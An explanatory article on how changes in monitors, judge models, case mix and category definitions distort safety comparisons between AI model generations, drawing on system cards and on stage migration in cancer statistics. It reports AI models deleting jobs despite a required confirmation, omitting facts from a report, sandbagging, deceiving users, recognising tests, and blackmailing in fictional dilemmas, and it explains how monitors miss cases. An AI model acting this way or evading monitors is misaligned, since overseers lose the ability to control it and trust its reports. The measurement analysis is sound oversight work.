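# How improving detection tools can distort safety comparisons between AI model generations

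## What is compared when a new model is called safer

AI developers release their large models in successive generations, and they usually publish evidence of how each new model behaves, such as how often it lies about its own work or helps a user commit fraud. A claim that a new generation is safer than the last relies on a measurement of each model. Between releases, developers change the tests, automated graders and risk categories that produce those measurements, so a difference between two published figures can come from a change in the model, the measurement method, or both.

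OpenAI has published a short series of such figures for deception, by which it means a response that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. For its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company ran an automated monitor over a large set of conversations representative of ordinary use. The monitor checks the chain of thought, the text that a reasoning model writes before it answers. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3 and about 2.1% of those from its successor, GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, gives figures for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Those figures are based on conversations from pre-release A/B tests, in which a company serves different versions of a product to different users.

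| Model | Responses flagged as deceptive | Conversations | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 4.8% | representative of production use | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | about 2.1% | representative of production use | August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | pre-release A/B-test traffic | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | pre-release A/B-test traffic | December 2025 |

Read in order, the deception rates halve, then more than triple, then fall by four fifths. The increase may mean that GPT-5.1 really was that much worse than GPT-5, that the A/B traffic held more of the requests that provoke deception, or that the monitor had got better at catching it. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2's rate was "slightly lower than GPT-5", but printed no new GPT-5 figure beside it and did not state whether the monitor was the one from August. The comparison within each card is fairly firm, but a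 reader who wants to know whether OpenAI's models became more honest over the year has to rely on the comparison across the two cards, which is not.

### From scenario to headline

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety findings at release. OpenAI's two documents above are examples. A detection tool is anything people use to find bad behaviour in a model, such as the chain-of-thought monitor, a set of test questions or a human rater.

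Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July, clearly shows how a developer uses a detection tool to draw safety claims from a model's behaviour. Its main alignment evidence is an automated behavioural audit, in which one AI model probes another in simulated scenarios and a third scores the transcripts. The audit starts from about 1,600 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Some are attempts at misuse, some give the model a chance to misbehave on its own initiative, and others are routine work. An investigator model runs each scenario twice, which makes about 3,200 sessions for every model under study. The investigator can write the tested model's instructions, play the user, supply tools and fake their results, and rewind the conversation to try another approach.

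Each session leaves a transcript. In one that Anthropic published, a user asked Opus 5 to clean up a batch of jobs. A system reminder then required the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before any deletion. Opus 5 reasoned that the earlier request was enough confirmation and deleted all 120 jobs.

The transcript then goes to a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's outputs. For Opus 5, the judge was Claude Mythos 5, a sibling model. The judge gives scores of up to 10 on several dozen dimensions, including "ignoring explicit constraints", which covers behaviour like deleting the jobs. Anthropic averages each dimension over all the sessions, so the 120 deleted jobs contribute only slightly to one of the averages. Anthropic also groups the dimensions into families such as misuse, dishonesty and uncooperative behaviour. On ignoring constraints, Opus 5 did slightly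 worse than Mythos 5 and about as well as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It did better than both on most other dimensions, and Anthropic calls it "our most aligned model to date" on the audit in the summary at the front of the card.

The judge scores nearly every transcript on every dimension, so even a conversation about someone's personal finances gets a score for harmful sexual content. A low average may therefore mean that the model behaves well, or that few scenarios gave it an opportunity to behave badly. Anthropic acknowledges this and writes that the scores are "valuable primarily for comparing between models". Such comparisons work as long as every model was tested with the same scenarios, investigators and judge. That seems to be true within the Opus 5 card, since each model's average rests on about 3,200 sessions, but it may not be true of a score copied from last year's card.

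Judge models also make mistakes, which can differ from those people make. For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI compared its factual-error grader with human raters and found that they agreed on 75% of claims. When staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader tended to correctly spot errors the raters had missed. A developer that replaces human raters with such a grader should therefore expect to record more errors in the same answers.

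The developer also chooses which older model to compare the new one with. Anthropic reported that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5. Either comparison could have been the headline. OpenAI's 1.6% is likewise a large improvement on GPT-5.1 but a marginal one on GPT-5.

Some safety claims assign a model to a category instead of reporting a rate. A threshold is the level of capability or risk at which a developer moves a model into a higher category and must apply stronger safeguards. For example, Anthropic's upper threshold for chemical and biological weapons is the point at which a model could replace the scarce, world-leading experts a team would otherwise need to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 fell short of this threshold.

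### Four things that can change

Only a change in the model is a change in safety, but the reported figure can also differ between releases because the tool's power to detect, the mix of cases, or the definition of the categories has changed.

A detection tool's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags. OpenAI estimated the sensitivity of its August deception monitor, which it called recall, at 84%, so the monitor would catch about 84 of every 100 deceptive conversations like those in its validation set. Specificity is the share of non-cases that a tool leaves unflagged. A monitor with a specificity of 99% raises a false alarm on one honest response in a hundred. OpenAI did not publish the monitor's specificity, but it did publish an estimate of its precision, the share of flags that are correct, at 81%.

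Precision is a poor substitute because it depends on how common the behaviour is. If 20 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, a monitor with 84% sensitivity and a hypothetical 99% specificity flags about 17 of the 20 and about 10 of the 980 honest ones, so roughly 63% of its flags are right. On a validation set that is half deceptive, about 99% of the same monitor's flags are right. Precision measured on an internal dataset may therefore not carry over to live traffic, where deception is rare.

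Sensitivity can also fall when the tool is unchanged, because the new model's output reveals less. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section to the web version of the GPT-5.2 system card reporting that the model's chain of thought was somewhat less monitorable than GPT-5's, meaning that a monitor reading it could infer less about the model's behaviour. The drop was clearest in tests of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. The monitor missed more cases, and the misses that staff inspected appeared to be genuine.

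That finding affects how the table above should be read. If GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 deceived users equally often, and false alarms are ignored, a fall in the monitor's sensitivity from 84% to 64% would by itself turn 2.1% into 1.6%. OpenAI has not reported a loss of that size on live traffic, and the monitorability tests used other tasks, so this is only a possibility, but it is plausible enough to leave the small gain over GPT-5 in doubt. The gain over GPT-5.1 is much harder to explain this way, because sensitivity would have had to fall to about 17%.

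The fall in recorded deception from o3 to GPT-5 is also well supported. OpenAI found GPT-5's reasoning more monitorable than o3's, which should have raised the newer model's recorded rate. Tests quite different from the monitor also showed a fall, with the deception rate dropping from 47% to 17% on coding tasks that contained obstacles the model could not get past.

The same tension has returned with newer models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, a news article on OpenAI's September 2026 release, reports both the company's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date and the finding that its chain of thought is harder to monitor. OpenAI called Astra "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than GPT-5.6 Sol.

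More often, the developer or an outside tester changes the tool, usually for the better. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measures whether Claude models can tell its tests from real use. This ability contributes to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. When testing Opus 5, the institute wrote new prompts that bring out the ability more effectively. Accuracy was 95% for Opus 5, 88% for Mythos 5 and 86% for Opus 4.8, and the institute noted that the new prompts had raised the figures for every model. Because it also retested the older models with these prompts, readers can see that Opus 5 leads by several points. If it had tested only Opus 5 and compared the result with old figures, part of the prompts' effect would have looked like a change in the model.

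A developer may also add a new kind of tool, such as a white-box method, which reads or changes a model's internal activations instead of only observing its outputs. In one expense-auditing task, Anthropic translated Opus 5's activations into short phrases and found "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's visible text mentioned a grader. A judge that saw only the transcript could still have marked Opus 5 down, because the model's visible reasoning included a promise to note that two charges overlapped, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note.

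Case mix is the make-up of the scenarios or tasks on which a developer measures a rate, and changing it can move the rate a lot even when the model and the grader stay the same. OpenAI's tests for jailbreaks (prompts that try to get round a model's refusals) are an example. In August 2025, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe responses at rates of 0.995 to 0.999, depending on the category. In December, GPT-5.2 Thinking scored 0.975. By then OpenAI had removed the prompts on which all its models, including old ones, were consistently safe, because those prompts were no longer informative. Removing easy prompts lowers the score even if the model hasn't changed. On the filtered set, GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1, which scored 0.959.

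OpenAI replaced its standard test for disallowed content for the same reason, and built the new one around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. That choice probably biases comparisons the other way, in favor of the new model, because the test targets the old models' failures and is easier for a new model with different weaknesses.

Anthropic's audit has also changed. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, by hugobowne, reports that the audit of the earlier Claude Mythos Preview used 2,300 sessions from about 1,150 scenarios, roughly 450 fewer scenarios than Opus 5 faced. The two models' averages therefore cover different sets of situations.

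Definitions are the least visible of the four. One of OpenAI's deception tests asks questions about images that the testers have removed, and counts it as a failure if the model answers anyway. OpenAI reported a single rate in August but split it in two in December, after noticing that some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a bare integer, which left the model no room to say the image was missing. GPT-5.2 failed 88.8% of the strict prompts and 54% of the lenient ones; GPT-5.1 had failed about 34% of each. The published rate shifts by tens of points depending on whether an integer supplied on demand counts as deception or obedience. That choice doesn't explain the whole difference between the models, since GPT-5.2 also did worse on the lenient prompts.

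Thresholds also change. Anthropic's test for novel weapons used to be whether a model could significantly help threat actors. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi objected that the current wording, about scarce expertise, is strictly harder to meet. A model whose abilities would have put it in the higher class under the old wording can now stay in the lower one.

Several of these changes can happen at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026) is a model card, Google's name for a shorter document of the same kind. It includes a notice that the company has refined its graders to reduce false positives and false negatives and has updated its sets of queries, so the results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier cards. The card gives only differences from the previous model, such as a drop of 5.45 percentage points on the multilingual safety test, where lower is better.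 Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February, includes the same notice. The company is more candid about this than most developers, but nobody outside it can combine the results from successive cards to work out a trend.

### The question, and the precedent in medicine

The change in safety between an old model and a new one is how much their rates of misbehaviour would differ if both were tested with the same tool, on the same cases, under the same definitions. This difference covers only the part of safety that the tool can measure. Any other difference between the published figures is an effect of measurement.

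Changes in detection can bias the comparison in either direction. A developer that improves its monitor between releases may publish a higher rate of misbehavior for a better model, and be criticized publicly because it monitored more closely. If the monitor instead catches less over time, the published rate falls and the developer is praised. Distrusting every reported improvement would not solve this, because it would dismiss large, well-supported gains, such as the one from o3 to GPT-5, and would not reveal progress that better detection has hidden.

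The same problem arose in cancer medicine decades earlier. Doctors assign a cancer a stage, from I to IV, according to how far it has spread, and compare survival within each stage. A more sensitive scan finds small spread that an older one missed, which moves some patients to a later stage. Oncologists call this stage migration. Those patients were the sickest in the early group but are among the healthiest in the late one, so moving them can raise average survival in both groups even though nobody lives longer, as a 1985 study of lung cancer found.

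## How a better tool changes the numbers when nothing else changes

The effect in the cancer data is an example of the Will Rogers phenomenon, in which moving one case between two groups raises, or lowers, the averages of both. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells (1985) took the name of their paper, *The Will Rogers phenomenon*, from a joke credited to the comedian Will Rogers, that migrants who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Changing the detection tool can produce this effect in AI safety figures, but it more often distorts them in other ways, which need different remedies.

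### Moving a case between two groups

Suppose a regulator sorts AI systems into two groups, cleared and restricted. The five cleared systems cause harm in 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9 of every 1,000 sessions, and the three restricted ones in 20, 30 and 40. The regulator then adopts a better test, which detects a dangerous ability in the system that causes harm in 9 of every 1,000 sessions, and the regulator moves that system to the restricted group. All eight systems behave as before.

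| Mean harm rate per 1,000 sessions | Old test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared systems | 3 | 1.5 |
| Restricted systems | 30 | 24.75 |
| All eight systems | 13.125 | 13.125 |

As with the re-staged patients, the worst case in one group has become the best in the other, so both groups look safer.

To get the general condition, let the first group have n cases with mean a, and the second have m cases with mean b. Move a case of value x from the first to the second. The first group's total drops by x and it now has n − 1 cases, while the second group's total grows by x and it now has m + 1. The new means are:

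first group: (na − x) / (n − 1) = a + (a − x) / (n − 1)

second group: (mb + x) / (m + 1) = b + (x − b) / (m + 1)

The mean of the group that x leaves falls when x is greater than a, and the mean of the group it joins falls when x is less than b. Both means therefore fall exactly when a < x < b, and both rise exactly when b < x < a. In the example, 9 lies between 3 and 30, so the means fall by 6/4 and 21/4. If the better test had instead caught one of the systems with a harm rate of 1, the reclassification would not have produced a Will Rogers effect, because the cleared mean would have risen to 3.5 while the restricted mean fell to 22.75.

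A better test can also make both groups look worse. Starting again from the original groups, suppose the test shows that the restricted system with a harm rate of 20 was flagged by mistake, and the regulator clears it. The mean harm rate then rises from 3 to about 5.8 in the cleared group and from 30 to 35 in the restricted group.

The overall mean stays at 13.125 in every version because the same eight harm rates go into it. Both group means can fall without changing it only because the restricted group, which has the higher mean, grows from three systems to four. A regulator that publishes the two means without the group sizes hides this growth, and one that publishes only the cleared mean would seem to have halved the harm.

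Group averages can even improve when every case gets worse. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) gives an example with three people, in an argument against judging a population by adding up the average welfare of each generation. Two people with welfare levels of 21 and 31 are born in the first period, and one with a level of 11 is born in the second. In the alternative, all three lose one unit, and the person who had 21 is born in the second period instead. The averages rise from 26 to 30 and from 11 to 15. In the regulator's case, if all eight systems also became more harmful by 1 per 1,000 sessions, the better test would still lower the cleared mean to 2.5 and the restricted mean to 25.75. Both means would fall despite any uniform deterioration smaller than 1.5 per 1,000 sessions.

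The Will Rogers effect requires two groups and an outcome that stays the same when a case changes group, as a patient's survival does after re-staging. Most figures in system cards give the share of all responses that a tool flagged, so the effect does not apply to them, but it could distort an average severity. If a new monitor also flags lies that are milder than those the old one caught but worse than the typical unflagged response, average severity falls among both flagged and unflagged responses. A developer that reported the average severity of its confirmed incidents would then appear to have improved its model even if the model's behavior had not changed.

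### How sensitivity changes a raw rate

A raw rate depends on the tool's errors as well as on the model. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive the relationship for medical tests, and it applies equally to a monitor that reads AI outputs. Let p be the true rate of misbehaviour, s the tool's sensitivity and c its specificity. The tool flags a share s of the real cases, which make up p of all responses, and wrongly flags a share 1 − c of the remaining 1 − p. The observed rate is therefore:

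observed rate = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Suppose an old model misbehaves in 4% of responses, and the developer's tool catches half the cases and raises no false alarms. In 1,000 responses, the tool flags 20 of the 40 bad ones, so the developer publishes a rate of 2.0%. The next model misbehaves in only 3% of responses, but by then the developer has a tool that catches 90% of cases. It flags 27 of the 30 bad responses, so the published rate rises by about a third, to 2.7%, even though the new model misbehaves less often.

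This reversal happens whenever the tool's sensitivity grows by a larger factor than the true rate shrinks. Here the true rate fell by a factor of 1.33, so any new tool that caught more than about 67% of cases would have made the new model look worse. Looking at the overall figure doesn't protect against this error, because the better tool changes that figure too. In a Will Rogers effect, by contrast, moving cases between groups changes the groups' averages but leaves the overall average the same.

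The obvious remedy is to retest the old model with the new tool. Its measured rate is then 3.6%, and dividing the new model's 2.7% by that gives 0.75, the true ratio. If the tool raises no false alarms and has the same sensitivity for both models, the sensitivity cancels out of the ratio. It doesn't cancel out of the difference, which is measured as 0.9 percentage points instead of the true 1. It is therefore safer to claim a reduction of a quarter than a reduction of 0.9 percentage points.

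If older models are not re-scored when a tool changes, a comparison can mix results from two tools. *Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) describes a public leaderboard for the safety of AI models that control robots. The original evaluator had a defect that made its safety cost rise with success at the task, so more capable models could appear more dangerous. A later revision fixed the defect but came with no note on whether old and new scores were comparable, and 26 of the 30 entries still have scores compatible with the old code. Someone who tests a new model today and looks up a rival's score may therefore be comparing scores from two different evaluators. Re-scoring the entries with the revised evaluator would fix that, but the paper did not test whether that evaluator agrees with human judgements of safety.

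### When running both models on one tool is not enough

A re-run restores the true ratio only if the tool raises no false alarms and is equally sensitive to both models. Suppose the new tool's specificity is 99% instead of 100%. The measured rate is then 4.56% for the old model and 3.67% for the new one. Almost one percentage point of each figure is false alarms, and because this part hardly changes between the models, the true reduction of 25% is measured as about 20%.

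If the tool's false-alarm rate stays fixed, the dilution gets worse as models improve and misbehaviour gets rarer. With true rates of 0.4% and 0.3%, the same tool gives 1.36% and 1.27%, so a reduction of a quarter looks like one of about 7%.

Researchers who work with medical records and vaccines have met the same problem. *A New Method for Assessing How Sensitivity and Specificity of Linkage Studies Affects Estimation* is about studies that join separate databases to count events. In its example, 10% of one group and 5% of another have the event, so the true ratio is 2, but a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% reduce the observed ratio to 1.46. In *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, Eusebi, Speybroeck and colleagues (2023) simulated studies of 10,000 people and compared the odds of infection in the vaccinated with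 those in the unvaccinated. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in both groups, the typical estimate of this odds ratio was 1% to 3% too high. With 99% specificity it was 8% to 38% too high, which made the vaccine look less effective than it was. The 38% error came from a simulation in which sensitivity also differed between the groups.

False alarms probably don't explain the fall in deception that OpenAI reported from o3 to GPT-5. The monitor's readings were 4.8% for o3 and 2.1% for GPT-5, and its estimated sensitivity was 84%. With no false alarms, the true rates would be about 5.7% and 2.5%, a fall of 56%. With a 1% false-alarm rate (99% specificity), they would be about 4.6% and 1.3%, a fall of 71%. So if the monitor worked equally well on both models, false alarms would have made the improvement look smaller than it was.

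Unequal sensitivity is a more serious problem, because it can bias the comparison in either direction. Suppose the true rate of misbehaviour falls from 4% in the old model to 3% in the new one, and the tool has no false alarms but catches 90% of the old model's cases and only 60% of the new model's. The tool would report 3.6% and 1.8%, so misbehaviour would seem to have halved when it fell by a quarter. If the sensitivities were swapped, the tool would report 2.4% for the old model and 2.7% for the new one, and the improvement would look like a decline. Such a gap in sensitivity can arise when a newer model writes down less of its reasoning, or when it behaves better because it recognises a test (evaluation awareness). Running both models on the same day with the same tool doesn't remove the gap.

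In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) describes two judge models that marked the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's marks put it 12.7 points behind, and the other's put it 11.5 points behind. The confidence intervals excluded zero, so an ordinary check for statistical noise would have supported the wrong conclusion. Both judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers were Qwen's. The test measured knowledge rather than safety, but a judge that marks transcripts for deception could fail in the same way.

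If the developer knows the tool's error rates, it can solve the formula for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee et al., 2025) applies it to judge models. To use it, the developer needs a validation set, a sample of outputs whose true labels people have established. That sample often limits how precise the correction can be. Edwards and colleagues give the example of a rapid HIV test that was positive for 12 of 225 pregnant people, or 5.3%. With an estimated sensitivity of 94.1% and specificity of 96.9%, the corrected figure is 2.4%. But the specificity estimate came from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive, and the corrected figure has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than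 the figure itself.

When two groups are compared, Edwards and colleagues recommend estimating error rates separately for each, unless there is reason to think the rates are the same. For AI models this is expensive, because each model needs a new set of human labels. Fiedler reused the old labels for the biology questions, and the correction made the error worse. Gemma 3 now appeared 33 points behind according to one judge and 22 according to the other. Using separate labels for each model and a different correction method correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. When a judge is this inaccurate at marking one of the models, it is better to make a weaker claim.

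### Cut-offs and case mix

Many tools produce a score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which it counts as misbehaviour. Lowering the cut-off flags more real cases but also more innocent ones, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. Suppose a developer lowers the cut-off on a judge's scores, raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% and reducing specificity from 99.5% to 97%. For a model with a true misbehaviour rate of 3%, the published rate rises from about 2.6% to 5.6%, even though the model and the judge's scores are unchanged.

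A cut-off can also separate two categories, in which case moving it can produce a true Will Rogers effect. If the regulator in the first example restricts systems above a cut-off and lowers that cut-off from 15 to 8, the system at 9 moves into the restricted group and both groups' means fall, even though no test has improved. If the regulator instead raises the cut-off to 25, the system at 20 is cleared and both means rise.

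A new rule can move cases both ways. *Knowledge Integration for Disease Characterization* (2018) used software to re-stage 250 breast cancer records under the eighth edition of the American staging manual, which uses additional biomarkers. Of the patients whom the seventh edition placed in stage IIB, 38% stayed there, 45% moved to an earlier stage and 18% moved to a later one. When patients move in both directions, whether a stage's average survival rises or falls depends on the outcomes of the particular patients who moved, and can't be determined from the group sizes alone.

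The mix of cases in an audit affects the overall rate of misbehavior even if the tool never errs. For example, an audit might contain misuse attempts and routine tasks. If the old model misbehaves in 10% of the misuse attempts and 1% of the routine tasks, and the new model in 8% and 0.8%, the new model is better at both. If half of the old audit was misuse attempts, the old model's overall rate was 5.5%. If the developer has since made the audit harder, so that 80% of it is misuse attempts, the new model's overall rate is 6.56%. The new model's rate is higher because the harder audit gives more weight to the scenarios in which both models do badly. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. It differs from the Will Rogers phenomenon, with which people sometimes confuse it, because no case has moved from one group to another.

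The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa developed a method that splits the difference between two overall rates into a part due to changes in the rate within each group and a part due to changes in the mix of groups, as *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* explains. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* applies the method to Danish breast cancer patients and gives the formula. The first part is the sum of the changes in each group's rate, weighted by the group's average share. The second is the sum of the changes in each group's share, weighted by the group's average rate. In the audit example, the new model's better behaviour lowers the overall rate by 1.37 percentage points and the harder mix raises it by 2.43, which gives the observed rise of 1.06. Anyone could do this calculation for a real audit if the developer published the rates and the number of sessions for each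 type of scenario.

Shifts of this kind are large enough to matter in real benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested 15 open-weight models on sets of 1,000 questions drawn from the same pool by four different methods. Changing only the method moved a model's average accuracy by up to 4.95 percentage points in English and 7.25 in Korean. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, leaving out one source of cases changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, although one change of source moved a model by five places. Ranking models on one set of cases is therefore usually more reliable than comparing scores from two different sets.

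### When a tool stops finding anything

A reading of zero is the hardest to interpret, because a tool that raises no false alarms and catches no real cases gives 0% whatever the true rate is. The correction formula then becomes zero divided by zero. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a tool in commercial use. An AI agent took food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore, and an automatic check decided whether each test conversation passed. The check reported no failures in 220 conversations, although a judge model had noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. The check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules, and the company had never connected it to the judge's findings. People reviewed a batch of 100 conversations in full and confirmed 23 defects, none of which the check had flagged.

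A tool can also report little misbehavior because developers trained the model on cases like those in the test. Suppose a test is meant to measure a model's wider tendency to misbehave. That tendency stays at 3%, but the training cuts the share of it that the test detects from 90% to 5%. The measured rate then falls from 2.7% to 0.15%. The result would be the same if the test still detected 90% and the tendency had really fallen to about 0.17%.

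*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on similar dilemmas, with answers that explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, reduced this to about 3%, and a larger set of the same kind reduced it to about 1%. Separate automated audits showed no matching improvement, and the researchers warned that such training can "reduce our ability to detect misalignment".

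They then trained the model on quite different data, conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. This brought the test rate down to a similar level with far less data, and the model also did better on the audit. The test rate alone would not have shown that difference. The same problem appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

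The pattern also occurs outside safety training. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) collected 24 studies of self-improving AI in which gains on the score used during development carried over only partly or not at all to a separate audit. In seven of them, the audited gains later reversed or failed to appear in repeat runs. The paper can't show how common the pattern is, because most of the studies it reviewed did not report the two scores in a way that would reveal a gap.

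### Which figures each mechanism distorts

A Will Rogers effect occurs only when a case moves between two groups and its value lies between their averages. A new tool or category boundary can cause this. Changes in sensitivity, false alarms or case mix distort rates in other ways, as does training on the test. Calling these Will Rogers effects would wrongly suggest that the overall figure can be trusted.

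| Mechanism | Direction of the error | Statistic affected | True Will Rogers effect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better tool or stricter rule moves an in-between case from cleared to restricted | Both groups look safer | Average harm in each group | Yes |
| A better tool or looser rule moves an in-between case from restricted to cleared | Both groups look more harmful | Average harm in each group | Yes |
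| The new model gets a more sensitive tool and the old figure stands | New model looks worse | Raw rate, and any ratio or difference | No |
| The same tool raises false alarms on both models | Real change looks smaller | Ratio and difference of raw rates | No |
| The tool catches a smaller share of the new model's cases | New model looks better | Raw rate, even after a re-run | No |
| The tool catches a larger share of the new model's cases | New model looks worse | Raw rate, even after a re-run | No |
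| The developer lowers the score that counts as misbehaviour | New model looks worse | Raw rate | No |
| The new test has more cases that provoke misbehaviour | New model looks worse | Overall rate, but not the rate for each type of case | No |
| The new test has fewer cases that provoke misbehaviour | New model looks better | Overall rate, but not the rate for each type of case | No |
| Training suppresses misbehaviour only on cases like those in the test | New model looks better | Raw rate on that test | No |

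## Evidence from cancer patients staged twice

When researchers stage the same patients twice, first by an old method and then by a new one, any change in survival within a stage must come from the staging, because each patient's survival time is the same under both methods. Researchers have done this for cancers of the lung, prostate and womb. Most patients are staged only once, so researchers have had to find other ways to judge how much of a rise in their survival is real.

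### Lung cancer before and after modern imaging

*The Will Rogers phenomenon* compared patients who began treatment for lung cancer in 1977 with patients treated at the same institutions between 1953 and 1964. A larger share of the 1977 patients survived six months, both overall and within each of the three main stages. Better treatment would be a natural explanation if these were the only figures available.

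However, the doctors of 1977 also had many new imaging methods, which revealed symptomless metastases (secondary tumours) that earlier doctors would have missed. The resulting stage migration raised survival in every stage.

Stage migration can't be the whole explanation, because it leaves overall survival unchanged, and overall survival had risen too. When the researchers looked at both groups using only the older kinds of diagnostic data, they found that the 1977 patients also had what they called a zero-time shift. Researchers usually count survival from the date of diagnosis, as Testa, Nahum and colleagues (1999) explain in *The «Will Rogers Effect» on Stage Grading*. A test that finds a cancer before it causes symptoms therefore lengthens measured survival even if it doesn't change the date of death. Suppose a patient will die in December whatever the doctors do. If symptoms lead to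 a diagnosis in August, the patient counts as a death within six months, but if a scan finds the tumour in March, the same patient counts as a six-month survivor.

To avoid both effects, Feinstein and colleagues sorted the patients by their symptoms, which a new scanner can't change. Sorted this way, the two groups had similar survival rates, which leaves little of the apparent improvement unexplained. The result covers only the first six months, so treatment may still have helped some patients later.

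In 1990, Feinstein and other colleagues published a more direct test, in which they staged one set of lung cancer patients with the old data and then again with all the new data. Under the traditional system of three stages, 15% of patients moved from stage I or II into stage III. Testa and colleagues give the six-month survival rates:

| Stage | Staged with old data | Staged with all data |
|---|---|---|
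| I | 83% | 89% |
| II | 61% | 62% |
| III | 39% | 44% |

The researchers repeated the exercise with a newer system that divided the disease into five stages. This time 25% of patients changed stage, and six-month survival rose by five to eight percentage points in each of stages I, II, IIIA and IIIB. Median survival in stage I rose from 31.6 months to 46.9, although no patient lived any longer. Having more stages describes patients more precisely, but it also creates more boundaries for them to cross when the tests improve.

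### Old biopsy slides, read again

Prostate cancer has a similar problem, caused by changes in scoring rather than scanners. Pathologists examine a sample of the tumour under a microscope and give it a Gleason score of up to 10, with higher scores for more aggressive-looking tissue. Over the years, they began giving higher scores to the same kind of tissue. In 2005, the urologist Peter Albertsen and colleagues published a study that measured the effect of this drift. Pathologists re-read old biopsy slides by the newer standards, and the team calculated the patients' death rate from prostate cancer using the original scores and then the new ones.

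The average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. With the original scores, the death rate was 2.08 per 100 person-years (for example, 100 patients followed for one year). With the new scores it was 1.50, which is 28% lower, even though the patients, slides and deaths were the same.

The two rates could differ because the researchers had standardised them, adjusting each to a common mix of Gleason scores. This is a normal precaution when one group of patients may be sicker than another, and it amounts to comparing men with the same score. But a man whose score rises from 6 to 7 on re-reading probably has a milder cancer than the men who scored 7 under the old standard, so the death rate among men with a score of 7 falls. The unadjusted death rate would not have changed.

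Standardising is usually a good way to correct for a change in case mix, but here it produced the error because the categories used for the adjustment had also changed. An AI developer could make the same mistake by adjusting its results for the seriousness of each test scenario, as rated by a judge model that has become stricter. The new model would then look better than it is.

Albertsen told Urology Times that anyone comparing new patients with old ones should have the old slides re-read "because the yardstick has changed", and likened the drift in scores to inflation.

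### What newer scans did to the figures

Positron emission tomography (PET) uses a radioactive tracer to show tumours that other scans can miss. American hospitals widely adopted it for lung cancer around 2000. In *Stage Migration, Selection Bias, and Survival*, Dinan, Curtis and colleagues (2012) followed 97,007 patients with non-small-cell lung cancer, the most common type of lung cancer. All were covered by Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Between 1998 and 2003, the share of patients whom doctors classified as advanced-stage rose from 44% to 50%, and two-year survival in stage IV rose from 8% to 11%. Two-year and four-year survival among all the patients did not change.

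A real gain of three points on a base of eight would be a large advance, but the flat overall figure makes one unlikely. That figure is strong evidence because it covers all patients, whatever their stage and whether or not they had the scan. Dinan and colleagues also found that doctors gave PET more often to patients with less advanced disease, who lived longer anyway, so comparing scanned with unscanned patients would have made the scan appear to prolong life.

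That qualification matters for an earlier study, *Positron emission tomography and improved survival in patients with lung cancer* (2008). Among 12,395 patients, those who had a PET scan died at a lower rate than those who did not, by 36% in stage IV and 23% in stage III, but there was no such difference in stages I and II. The paper's conclusion was that stage migration was responsible "at least in part", and the data could not have supported a much stronger one.

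Better scans can also help patients, because doctors choose treatments based on what the scans show. Reuters Health's *PET-CT improves preoperative staging of non-small cell lung cancer* (2009) describes a Danish trial that randomly assigned 98 patients to staging with a combined PET and CT scan and 91 to conventional staging. The PET-CT group had fewer chest operations, and fewer futile ones. Stage migration couldn't have produced that result, because the researchers compared whole groups formed at random and counted operations instead of survival by stage. Vella, Meyer and colleagues (2019), in *Association of Receipt of Positron Emission Tomography–Computed Tomography*, found that among 64,103 American veterans with lung cancer, those who had the scan were more likely to get treatment suited to their stage and less likely to die. That study was not randomised, so the same doubt about which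 patients get scanned applies to its lower death rate.

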